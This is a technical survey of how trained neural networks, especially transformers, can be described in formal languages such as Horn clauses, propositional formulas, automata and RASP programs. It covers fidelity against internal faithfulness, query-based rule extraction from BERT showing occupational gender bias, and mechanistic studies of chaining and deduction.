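# Logic, automata and programs as descriptions of what neural networks compute

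## What it means to describe a network faithfully in a formal language

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function gives good outputs on example data. The weights determine everything the network does, but they are nearly unreadable, because a modern language model has billions of them and a single weight means almost nothing alone. Researchers have therefore tried to restate trained networks, or pieces of them, in formal languages, mainly logical rules, finite automata and computer programs, whose grammar and meaning are exact. A person can read a short list of rules, and a theorem prover can work out what follows from it.

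The idea of describing a network in a formal language predates current models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, cites work from 1992 and 1996 that extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one symbol at a time. Such a description may only give the same outputs as the network, or its steps may also correspond to the steps the network takes to produce them. People often present evidence that the outputs match as if it supported the claim that the steps match too.

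### The transformer in brief

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take as input a string of tokens, or words and pieces of words. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) formalize the input layer in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. It turns each token into a vector (a list of $d$ numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The network then passes one vector per position through a fixed stack of layers.

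Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens it to a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

Attention moves information between positions. For position $i$, an attention head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$, using a "query" vector at $i$ and a "key" vector at $j$. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the "value" vectors $v_j$:

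$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $W_O$ is a matrix of learned weights. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. In models that generate text, a mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which treats every position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero (ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Transformers also apply layer normalization, which rescales each vector to keep its entries in a steady range. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, arguing that most of it can be folded into neighbouring weights. This makes a network easier to interpret, but Kolaitis and Sengupta caution that layer normalization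 can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how it is modelled, so a theorem about transformers without it may not hold for real ones.

Researchers usually try to describe a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for one behaviour, rather than a whole language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a circuit as a small directed graph of internal variables whose values suffice, "under specified interventions", to reproduce the behaviour. An intervention changes an internal value and records the effect on the output. The variables may be components, such as attention heads, or features, meaning directions in the space of activations that an analyst treats as single variables. The qualifier about interventions matters because, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, the circuit that researchers find depends on which variables they intervene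 on, as well as on how they draw the graph and measure success.

### Atoms, a formula and a map

A description of a network in a formal language has three parts. The atoms are basic statements, such as "token 3 is `if`" or "feature 12 is active". A formula or machine combines the atoms, and a map connects them to the network's inputs or internal activations.

The map between a network and the variables of its formal description is easy to overlook. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) extracted rules from the language model BERT, using atoms for a person's gender, occupation, period and location. BERT takes sentences, so they needed a scheme for turning each combination of atoms into a sentence and BERT's response into a yes or no. For internal activations, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at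 Once*, state that running a stretch of the network and then translating the result into the description's variables should give the same values as translating first and then running the description. The atoms seldom correspond to single neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that a trained network often matches a simple algorithm only after a change of coordinates, such as a rotation of the activation space.

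The choice of atoms can decide whether a restricted language is strong enough. Suppose a network that accepts or rejects snippets of Python code has learned the grammar rule that a `try` block needs an `except` or `finally` block. With the atoms "contains `try`", "contains `except`" and "contains `finally`", the rule is `try → except or finally`. Horn clauses, the most restricted language considered here, can't express this rule with these atoms because they forbid "or" in the conclusion.

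Rewriting the rule with the same atoms cannot turn it into Horn clauses. Blum and colleagues cite a theorem that Horn clauses can describe a set of accepted cases if and only if the set is closed under intersection, meaning that the intersection of any two accepted cases is also accepted. The network accepts {`try`, `except`} and {`try`, `finally`} but rejects their intersection, {`try`}. Replacing the atom "contains `except`" with "lacks `except`" turns the rule into `try and no-except → finally`, which is a Horn clause, even though the network has not changed.

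This freedom can also be abused, because a rich enough atom can express everything the network computes. If "the number of 1s is odd" counts as an atom, then a one-atom formula describes a network that checks for oddness but doesn't explain how the network does it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) treats the map formally, as a function from a network's hidden states to the states of an algorithm. If that function can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Parasite Features*.

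### Five languages

A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause joins literals with "or". Every clause can also be written as a rule with an arrow, meaning that if all the atoms on the left hold, at least one on the right holds. A Horn clause has at most one atom on the right. For example, `elif → if` is a Horn clause that is true of any valid Python snippet. If the right side is empty, the rule means that the atoms on the left never all hold together. Horn clauses are considerably less expressive than general clauses, but a computer can work out the consequences of a set of them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the set's size.

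Full propositional logic permits any combination of "and", "or" and "not", so the original `try` rule is allowed again. Every propositional formula has an equivalent in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold, but the equivalent can be much larger. Parity, the question whether a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s, is an example. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so a clause that leaves out even one bit would reject some string it should accept. Each clause must therefore mention all $n$ bits and can exclude only one string. Excluding every string with an even number of 1s takes $2^{n-1}$ clauses, or 512 for ten bits. A propositional formula also has a fixed number of atoms, so it applies only to inputs of a fixed length.

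First-order rules remove that limit by means of variables. In the standard treatment, which Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, follow, a string is a set of positions with an order and a label on each. The string `aba` has positions 1, 2 and 3, with `a` at 1 and 3 and `b` at 2. One can then write

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{close}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(y < x \wedge \text{open}(y))\bigr)$$

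to say that every closing bracket has an opening bracket somewhere before it, in a string of any length. Datalog is a rule language of this family. Its rules are Horn clauses with variables, and a rule may refer to its own conclusion. Two lines define what one can reach in a network of links: `reach(x,y) ← link(x,y)` and `reach(x,z) ← reach(x,y), link(y,z)`. A computer applies them over and over until nothing new appears. The self-reference adds power. No first-order formula over ordered positions expresses parity, whereas Datalog can carry "odd so far" from each position to the next.

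A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time, updating its state after each symbol. For parity it needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 flips it. The current state is the automaton's only memory of what it has read, so it can't perform tasks whose required memory grows with the input. For example, it can't decide whether a string has more `a`s than `b`s, because the difference between the two counts can be arbitrarily large.

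Programs are the most flexible of the five. The ones that matter most here come from RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In the variant C-RASP, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe it, information moves between positions in only one way, by counting. The operation

$$C(i) := \#[\,j \le i : B(j)\,]$$

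returns the number of positions up to $i$ at which the statement $B$ is true. A program for the `a`s-and-`b`s task counts both letters and compares the results. An attention head can imitate the count by weighting all earlier positions equally, which yields the fraction of them where $B$ holds.

### Expressiveness, learnability and checkability

All of these languages can be judged by their expressiveness, learnability and checkability. Expressiveness is which functions a language can state, and at what length. Learnability is how many queries to the network, or how much computing time, it takes to find a description. Checkability is how much work it takes to establish that a proposed description fits. Checking can take the most work of all. With just 30 yes-or-no atoms, comparing the description with the network on every input takes more than a billion runs of the network.

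A more expressive language can be harder to learn. Propositional logic can express everything that Horn clauses can and more. If the target is a set of Horn clauses, a known algorithm finds them with a polynomial number of queries, but learning arbitrary CNF formulas is much harder.

Similarly, a transformer may be able to compute a function that training won't produce. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs, by hand, a transformer that recognizes parity for strings of any length. It has two layers of two heads each and uses vectors of only nine numbers. Yet the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on parity failed to fit even their training data. The same team compared seven theories of what transformers can do, and found predictions that a task is hard much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. The latter typically rest on handmade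 constructions, which training isn't guaranteed to find. An expressiveness theorem therefore supplies candidates for what a trained network implements, but doesn't establish which one is correct, if any.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

A description matches a network behaviourally if it gives the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. The usual measure is fidelity, the fraction of $N$ test inputs on which network $f$ and description $g$ agree:

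$$\text{Fidelity}(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = g(x_i)]$$

A description's fidelity to a network is different from its accuracy on the task. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained a small network to classify breast tumours, fitted a decision tree to imitate it, and read 14 rules off the tree. The network was right in 94 percent of cases and the rules in 89 percent. Deleting three of the rules raised their accuracy to 92 percent. The shorter list is better at diagnosis, but it may not be a better account of the network, because the deletions could just as easily have removed a mistake that the rules shared with the network as one that was only in the rules.

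Agreement between rules and a network has two parts, which logicians call soundness and completeness. Rules are sound if the network predicts everything they derive, and complete if they derive everything it predicts. The rule "reject if `elif` appears without `if`" is sound if the Python network rejects every such snippet, but it is incomplete if the network also rejects snippets for a stray `try`.

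A description can agree with a network on every possible input and still not establish which steps the network takes. Parity, for example, can be computed by two methods that always give the same answer. One method keeps a running bit, as a program in *Instruction sequence size complexity of parity* (2014) does with a single auxiliary register that holds the parity of the bits read so far. The other counts all the 1s and then takes the remainder on division by two; the handmade transformer of 2022 works from such a total. On `1101`, the running bit goes 1, 0, 0, 1, while the counting method finds three 1s and gets a remainder of 1.

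An intervention can distinguish the two methods. We run each network on `1101` and `1001`, then replace its state at position 3 in the `1101` run with its state at the same position in the `1001` run. In a running-bit network, this changes the stored bit from 0 to 1, the final 1 flips it back to 0, and the output changes from odd to even. In a counting network that adds everything up at the last position, position 3 stores only its own symbol, which is 0 in both strings, so nothing changes.

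A description is internally faithful if its intermediate steps correspond to internal states of the network. Researchers test this by swapping values between runs. In the terms of Sutter and colleagues, a swap replaces a variable's value in the run on a base input with its value in the run on a source input, then lets the computation continue. The network and the description must give the same output after corresponding swaps, for every pair of inputs.

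Trained models can produce an automaton's outputs without following its steps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to report the order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles. A finite automaton that applies one shuffle at a time describes the correct outputs exactly, but they found no evidence that the models worked that way. The models learned one of two other mechanisms. Some combined neighbouring shuffles, then combined the results, and so on up the layers. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, which narrows down the possible answers, and computed the rest separately. The mechanism varied between training runs and sometimes significantly affected performance on long sequences. The steps matter in practice because two models that agree on the test set may differ outside it.

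Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, deliberately produced the same situation. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by looking for duplicates, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 scored above 96 percent, so the difference in method was not visible in the scores, but it was visible when they compared the models' internal representations.

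A faithful description must pass the swap test, but passing does not prove that a description is faithful. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on the parity of two bits. Two candidate algorithms passed the test perfectly, each at several places in the network. Sutter and colleagues give a more troubling case. In their example, a language model correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and an added neuron records whether the subject is male or female but feeds into nothing, so it cannot affect the outputs. If a variable is defined as the direction halfway between this idle neuron and the direction that controls the verb, swapping that variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can turn "is" into "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, a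 standard search method found false features of this kind in real models.

### Learning a description by asking questions

Many methods for finding a description follow a protocol from learning theory that Dana Angluin introduced. A learner tries to identify an unknown target using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks how the target classifies one input. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a complete hypothesis equals the target, and receives a counterexample if it doesn't. Angluin's algorithms for Horn formulas and for finite automata (L*) both work this way, refining the hypothesis after each counterexample.

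When the target is a trained network, the learner can answer a membership query by running the network once on the input. It can choose any input, including ones unlike the training data. Equivalence queries are harder because a single run can't show that a formula matches the network on every input. Blum and colleagues instead compare the two on a random batch of examples. The learner uses any example on which they disagree as a counterexample, and stops if they agree on the whole batch.

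This gives a statistical guarantee. If the hypothesis is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that $m$ independent samples all miss the error is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is about 5 percent for an error rate of 1 percent and 300 samples. The error rate is measured over the distribution that supplied the samples, so if the network behaves oddly on one rare phrase, the samples will miss it unless they include that phrase.

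An older division in the literature on rule extraction sorts methods by how they access the network. In the traditional terms, given by Alsowail and colleagues, decompositional methods read the weights and activations, pedagogical methods only query the network as a black box, and eclectic methods mix the two. Reading the weights can be highly faithful but demands a lot of computation. Query-only extraction scales better and works on any architecture, but it cannot support claims about the steps a network takes, because a running-bit network and a counting network would return the same answer to every query.

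## Horn clauses extracted from BERT

BERT is a language model that assigns a probability to each word that could fill the blank in a sentence such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". Blum and colleagues turned its choice between "He" and "She" into a yes-or-no function and extracted Horn clauses from that function using only queries. A typical result is `nurse and male → ⊥`, where ⊥ ("false") stands for an empty conclusion. The clause means that BERT does not choose "He" for a nurse.

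Angluin's algorithm for learning Horn formulas, which she published with Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt in 1992, assumes that a Horn formula describes the target exactly. This is unlikely to be true of a trained network, so Blum and colleagues set out to learn the target's Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn clauses that the target implies.

### Closure under intersection

We can write each input as the set of atoms that are true in it. We can then prove the theorem behind the `try` example, which is that Horn clauses can describe a collection of accepted sets if and only if the collection is closed under intersection.

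One direction is quick to prove. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both obey the rule `p and q → r`. If $x \cap y$ contains p and q, then $x$ and $y$ each contain p and q, and therefore r, so $x \cap y$ contains r too. If the conclusion is ⊥ instead, then $x$ lacks at least one atom on the left, and so does any subset of $x$, including $x \cap y$.

For the other direction, assume closure and take any rejected set $x$. We need a Horn clause that excludes $x$ and holds for every accepted set. If no accepted set contains $x$, the clause $x \to \bot$ works. Otherwise, by closure, the network accepts the intersection of all accepted sets that contain $x$. Since $x$ is rejected, this intersection can't equal $x$, so it must contain some extra atom $a$. Every accepted set that contains $x$ therefore contains $a$, so we can use the clause $x \to a$. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately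 correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, use the same argument to test whether a given set belongs to the closure.

Blum and colleagues give an example with four atoms, a, b, c and d, and the target "not a, and b or c". The target accepts six sets: {b}, {c}, {b,c}, {b,d}, {c,d} and {b,c,d}. Intersecting {b} with {c} gives the empty set, and intersecting {b,d} with {c,d} gives {d}. Adding these two gives all eight subsets of {b,c,d}, so the envelope is the single clause `a → ⊥`. The target rejects the empty set and {d}, but no Horn clause can exclude either without also excluding something the target accepts. The envelope therefore agrees with the target on 14 of the 16 possible inputs and wrongly accepts the other two. An envelope can make only this kind of error, because it accepts every input that the target accepts.

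### The envelope algorithm

The algorithm keeps a list of accepted sets, a list of rejected sets, and a "non-Horn" list for rejected sets that no Horn clause can exclude. It starts with no rules and repeats these steps:

1. Ask whether the current rules have the same envelope as the target. If they do, stop. If not, take the counterexample $x$.
2. If the target accepts $x$, add $x$ to the accepted list.
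3. If the target rejects $x$, look for a set $e$ on the rejected list that $x$ can shrink. The intersection $x \cap e$ must be smaller than $e$, the target must reject it (this takes a membership query), and it must not be on the non-Horn list already. Replace the first such $e$ with $x \cap e$. If there is none, add $x$ to the rejected list.
4. If some $e$ on the rejected list equals the intersection of the known accepted sets that contain it, move $e$ to the non-Horn list.
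5. Rebuild the rules. Each $e$ on the rejected list becomes the premise of a Horn rule, whose conclusion is every atom shared by all known accepted sets containing $e$, or ⊥ if there are no such sets. Each $e$ on the non-Horn list becomes the premise of a rule whose conclusion joins all the atoms missing from $e$ with "or".

Shrinking a rejected set in step 3 shortens the premise of its rule, which makes the rule more general. Each "or" rule from step 5 excludes one input, so the same counterexample can't come back. The algorithm discards these rules at the end. Blum and colleagues prove that the remaining Horn rules are the envelope, written with the fewest rules possible.

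The 1992 algorithm has no non-Horn list. When it receives an accepted counterexample, it deletes the clauses that the example violates and then discards the example. The table shows how both algorithms handle the same three counterexamples from the a, b, c, d target.

| Counterexample | Rules of the 1992 algorithm | Rules of the envelope algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| {d}, rejected | `d → a`, `d → b`, `d → c`, `d → ⊥` | `d → ⊥` |
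| {b,d}, accepted | `d → b` | `d → b` |
| {c,d}, accepted | none | `d → a or b or c` |

The 1992 algorithm has returned to its starting state, so it never finishes if it keeps receiving the same three counterexamples. The envelope algorithm has detected that {d} is the intersection of two accepted sets. If its next counterexample is {a}, it adds `a → ⊥`, and the equivalence query succeeds.

Borchmann and colleagues had already identified the underlying problem: the 1992 algorithm needs answers about the envelope, but the oracle gives answers about the target. The oracle would therefore return a counterexample such as {d} even when given a perfect envelope. Their solution uses a different question, "does A imply B?", which suits a human expert. A network can't answer either this question or an equivalence query in a single run.

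### How many queries it takes

Let $|V|$ be the number of atoms, $|\text{env}|$ the number of rules in the envelope, and $k$ the number of rejected sets that no Horn clause can exclude, which is 2 in the example. Blum and colleagues show that the two lists of rejected sets together never hold more than $|\text{env}| + k$ entries. A rejected counterexample either adds an entry or removes at least one atom from an existing entry, so there can be at most $(|V|+1)(|\text{env}|+k)$ of them. An accepted counterexample removes at least one atom from the conclusion of some rule, which can happen at most $|V|(|\text{env}|+k)$ times. Only rejected counterexamples trigger membership queries, at most one for each entry on the list. The totals are

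$$\text{equivalence queries} \le (2|V|+1)(|\text{env}|+k), \qquad \text{membership queries} \le (|V|+1)(|\text{env}|+k)^2$$

The theorem as printed has a different membership bound, $O(|\text{env}|^2 \cdot k^2 \cdot |V|)$. This must be a slip, because $k$ is zero for a Horn target and the printed bound would then allow no membership queries. With $k = 0$, the bound from the proof becomes roughly $|V|\,|\text{env}|^2$, which matches the known bound for the 1992 algorithm.

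For the four-atom example, the formulas allow up to 27 equivalence queries and 45 membership queries, although the target has only 16 inputs. The algorithm is worth using when there are many atoms and both the envelope and $k$ are small.

$k$ can be exponentially large. This is hard to avoid, because Blum and colleagues prove that learning Horn envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning arbitrary CNF formulas in polynomial time. Their proof gives every atom $v$ a negated copy $\bar v$ (written `no-v` in the rules below). The non-Horn clause `try → except or finally` then becomes the Horn clause `try and no-except and no-finally → ⊥`. Any CNF clause can be rewritten this way. Two further rules tie each copy to its original: `v and no-v → ⊥`, which is Horn, and `v or no-v`, which is not.

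The envelope of the rewritten formula drops only the rules of the form `v or no-v`, so translating the copies back recovers the original formula. An algorithm that learned envelopes quickly would therefore learn CNF quickly. Blum and colleagues cite earlier results that make this unlikely. Equivalence queries alone are not enough for CNF, and membership queries don't help if certain one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

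For $n$ atoms with their copies and a formula that accepts everything, the consistent inputs make each atom either true or false, so there are $2^n$ of them. Their intersections can also leave an atom undecided, so the closure has $3^n$ members. This makes $k = 3^n - 2^n$, which is $58{,}025$ for ten atoms. The algorithm is slow mostly when $k$ is large, and the envelope is then of little use as a description of the target, because it wrongly accepts all $k$ inputs.

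*Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (Persia and Ozaki, 2022) puts negated copies to practical use, extracting rules from a small network trained on synthetic records based on data from liver cancer patients. The copies doubled the number of yes-or-no attributes from 102 to 204. After 100 equivalence queries and about 60 hours of computation, the rules disagreed with the network on 5.8 percent of test inputs. However, the rules typically had around 40 atoms on the left, which is a lot for a person to read.

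### The experiment on BERT

Blum and colleagues started with 60 occupations that earlier work had found to be the most gender-biased for BERT. They filled a template with data about real people from Wikidata, measured how much more probable "He" was than "She", and picked ten clearly biased occupations. For example, "She" had a probability of 79 percent and "He" 7 percent for a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934.

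The template was "___ was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]". The 26 atoms were five periods, nine continents or regions, ten occupations and two genders. For a membership query, the learner turned a profile into a sentence and checked whether the model's pronoun matched the gender in the profile. A profile could also omit an attribute, in which case the sentence used a phrase such as "an unknown place". The algorithm needs these partial profiles because it intersects profiles, keeping only the attributes they share. For example, intersecting the profiles of a nurse born in Europe and a nurse born in Africa removes the continent.

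The team tested BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, each in a base and a large version. They capped the number of equivalence queries at 50, 100 or 200 and ran each setting ten times. One run on a base model took about 1, 3 or 13 hours depending on the cap, and one on a large model about 2, 5 or 15 hours. With 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in every run of every model:

- `priest and female → ⊥`
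- `nurse and male → ⊥`
- `mathematician and female → ⊥`
- `footballer and female → ⊥`
- `banker and female → ⊥`

The large models also produced `dancer and male → ⊥` in all ten runs, whereas the base models ruled out male dancers only in combination with particular continents. A few rules had a conclusion other than `⊥`. All ten runs on BERT-large gave `lawyer and female → Australia`, so among the profiles that the algorithm had tried, the model chose "She" for a lawyer only if the sentence mentioned Australia. The rule might not hold for other profiles, because a rule's conclusion is whatever the known accepted examples have in common. If the learner has found only one accepted male fashion designer, born before 1875 in the Americas, it will produce both `fashion designer and male → before 1875` and `fashion designer and male → Americas`. Each of these two rules appeared in eight of the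 ten runs on BERT-large.

The five shared rules are good evidence about how these models complete this template, because they are consistent across runs and agree with the direct measurements of pronoun probabilities. They provide no evidence about how the models arrive at a pronoun, since the rules were learned without examining the models' internals. They also might not hold for other wordings. Blum and colleagues cite work in which changing the tense of a template changed the measured link between gender and occupation.

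The experiment is also small enough that it doesn't need a learning algorithm. The template has six options for the period, ten for the place and eleven for the occupation, including a blank in each case, so it yields only 660 sentences. Running a model on all of them would show its complete behaviour on the template.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, returned to the same four models with nearly the same template. They point out that the Horn experiment had no statistical guarantee because it capped the number of equivalence queries. Their method fits a decision tree to a random sample large enough to guarantee, with 90 percent confidence, that the tree disagrees with the model on at most 20 percent of inputs. Collecting the samples took between 85 and 510 seconds. The trees confirmed the occupational bias, and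 the most common rule was `nurse → female`. This template was even smaller, with 360 sentences, and some of the samples needed for the guarantee were larger than that.

### Constraints and programs

The rules extracted from BERT are constraints, each of which permits or forbids a complete profile. Horn clauses can also serve as a program, like the Datalog rules for `reach`. In forward chaining, a computer applies the rules to some facts until nothing new appears. For example, given the fact A and the rules `A → B` and `A and B → C`, the program derives B and then C.

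Horn programs can compute only monotone functions, meaning that adding a fact never removes a conclusion, because every earlier derivation still works. They can compute every monotone function, since any such function can be written as a list of sufficient conditions, with one rule for each. Checking whether a set of facts satisfies a constraint need not be monotone. For example, `elif → if` permits the empty set, forbids {`elif`}, and permits {`elif`, `if`}.

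If a network worked by forward chaining, the rules would describe its steps as well as its outputs. The BERT experiment can't show whether BERT works this way, but other researchers have trained transformers on chaining tasks and examined their internals.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The input listed the tree's edges in random order, then a goal and the root, and the network had to output the path from the root to the goal. It found the correct path in 99.7 percent of unseen trees. Each edge acts like a Horn rule with one premise, and the network applies these rules backwards from the goal. The first layer copies the starting node of each edge to the position that holds its end. In each of the five later layers, the head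 finds the edge that leads to the current node and copies that edge's starting node to the last position, so the network climbs five edges in total.

The team tested this account by intervention, which gives much stronger evidence than matching outputs. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, then its output on one tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node there. They made such swaps for every layer, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

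The account is incomplete for longer paths. The network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them up later. Replacing the stored paths had a significant effect for paths longer than five edges but none for short paths. The last two layers also use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends. A faithful description of the network would have to include this heuristic, even though it isn't a deduction.

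### How far chaining can go in one pass

A network that joins stretches of path it has already found, instead of climbing one edge per layer, can at least double the length it covers with each layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found this method in trained transformers, where the vector for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it. The method explained almost all the examples the researchers analysed, but the models still struggled on larger graphs, and making the models bigger didn't help.

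Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in graphs of diameter up to $3^L$ (the diameter is the longest distance between connected nodes). Training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards the algorithm, but training on graphs beyond it favours a heuristic based on how many links each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the team removed graphs beyond the limit from the training data.

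Paths only involve rules with one premise, but Horn rules can have several. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained transformers on randomly generated Horn problems whose rules had one to three premises. The transformers had to predict directly whether a query followed from the facts. The table shows their accuracy on problems that need six rounds of forward chaining, where guessing would get about half right.

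| Layers | One premise per rule | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 68% | 59% |
| 4 | 92% | 77% | 60% |
| 8 | 95% | 93% | 81% |

Rules with one premise are easy to combine. For example, `A → B` and `B → C` give `A → C`, and repeating this step covers a chain of length $\delta$ in about $\log_2 \delta$ layers. Combining rules with several premises produces longer and longer rules, and their number can grow exponentially. Forward chaining avoids this growth but takes one layer per round. Vompa and Tammet used probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's activations, to find when the answer became available. In an eight-layer network, the answer settled after about $\log_2 \delta$ layers for rules with one premise, but after about $\delta$ layers for rules with three.

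These results fit a network that combines rules when it can and otherwise chains forward, but a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. The depth the networks needed also doesn't fit this explanation. Forward chaining should need about six layers for these problems, but the networks needed far more before their direct answers were as reliable as answers with the steps written out. Vompa and Tammet increased the depth from 8 to 128 layers to close that gap. They suggest that the networks learn something between combining rules and forward chaining.

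Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every Horn problem in one pass. Deduction with Horn clauses takes an ordinary computer linear time, but it is P-complete, meaning it is as hard to parallelize as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that uses such steps to find paths in either direction through trees of any depth.

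Networks can also get such problems right without deducing anything. Deduction is monotone, so adding rules can make more queries provable but never fewer. In Vompa and Tammet's original data, the right answer was correlated with the number of rules (0.28) and more strongly with the number of times the query appeared (0.43). A network that relied on counting would therefore have matched a Horn program on many of the original problems. Vompa and Tammet added matched pairs of problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlations to 0.02 and 0.08.

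There is less evidence about language models trained on ordinary text. *A Implies B* (2024) studied how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B apply a single rule. Each prompt gave two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, and asked for the truth value of one variable. Replacing the outputs of attention heads with those from a prompt that asked a different question revealed four groups of heads that act in sequence. The first group finds the relevant rule, the second moves it to the position where the answer will start, the third looks up the facts, and the fourth picks the answer. The models do little with the rules until they reach the question. The process resembles one step of backward chaining, but the models wrote a correct proof and answer only 70 to 86 percent of the time. Small three-layer transformers trained only on this task were almost perfectly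 accurate but mixed the steps together.

### What Horn clauses cannot say

A rule may be missing from an envelope because the network has no such regularity, or because the rule needs an "or" in its conclusion, which Horn clauses don't allow. Suppose BERT chose "He" for singers who were born before 1875 or who live in Africa, and for no other singers. The constraint would be `singer and male → before 1875 or Africa`, and the envelope would omit it.

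A Horn program also can't let a new fact cancel a conclusion. From `bird → flies` and the fact "bird", it derives "flies", and it still does so if "penguin" is added. Transformers can easily cancel a conclusion, since a new token can draw attention away from an older one. Written as a constraint, the exception would be `bird → flies or penguin`, which again isn't a Horn clause because its conclusion contains an "or".

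The same restriction applies to "only if". The rules `nurse → she` and `dancer → she` give two sufficient conditions for "she" but don't rule out others. Saying that "she" occurs only with nurses and dancers requires `she → nurse or dancer`, which is not a Horn clause. A Horn clause can express "only if" when there is a single condition, as in `she → nurse`.

Negated copies solve some of these problems. If the input includes the atom "not a penguin", then `bird and not-a-penguin → flies` is a valid Horn rule. But the negated atom has to be supplied in the input. If "penguin" is something the program derives, no Horn rule can conclude "not a penguin" from the failure to derive "penguin". In a neural network, a later layer can respond to an earlier neuron being inactive, and describing that requires a language with negation.

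## Propositional formulas for single neurons and ReLU networks

Propositional logic has the negation and the unrestricted "or" that Horn clauses lack. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) traces logical characterizations of neural networks back to McCulloch and Pitts, who used propositional expressions to describe networks of threshold neurons. A threshold neuron takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and outputs 1 ("fires") if their weighted sum reaches a threshold. Every such neuron has a propositional formula that matches it exactly, because one can list all its possible inputs, but finding a formula short enough to read is difficult.

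### Threshold neurons and M-of-N rules

Suppose a neuron has inputs a, b, c and d, with weights 3, 2, 2 and −1, and a threshold of 4. Early methods of rule extraction searched for sets of input values that make the neuron fire whatever the other inputs are. To test a set, one assumes the worst about the rest. If a and b are on, the sum is 5, and it is still 4 if d is on too, so `a and b` suffices. So does `a and c`, by the same calculation. If b and c are on, the sum is 4, but d would bring it down to 3, so d has to be off. The neuron therefore computes

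`(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c and not d)`

An "or" of "ands" like this is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and each "and" is a term.

The sign of a weight shows whether its input helps by being on or off, so a complete search goes through every subset of the inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and a hundred have more than $10^{30}$. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) say this exponential growth is why methods that work from a network's internal connections typically scale only to very small networks.

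The formula itself can also be large. Take a neuron with ten inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 5. It fires when at least five inputs are on, so its DNF needs a term for every choice of five, which makes 252 terms. None is redundant, because when exactly five inputs are on, only the term for those five is true. Conjunctive normal form needs 210 clauses of six atoms each, one for every group of six inputs, because the neuron fires only if every such group contains an input that is on. The Horn envelope accepts every combination of inputs and contains no rules, because intersecting sets of five or more inputs can produce any smaller set.

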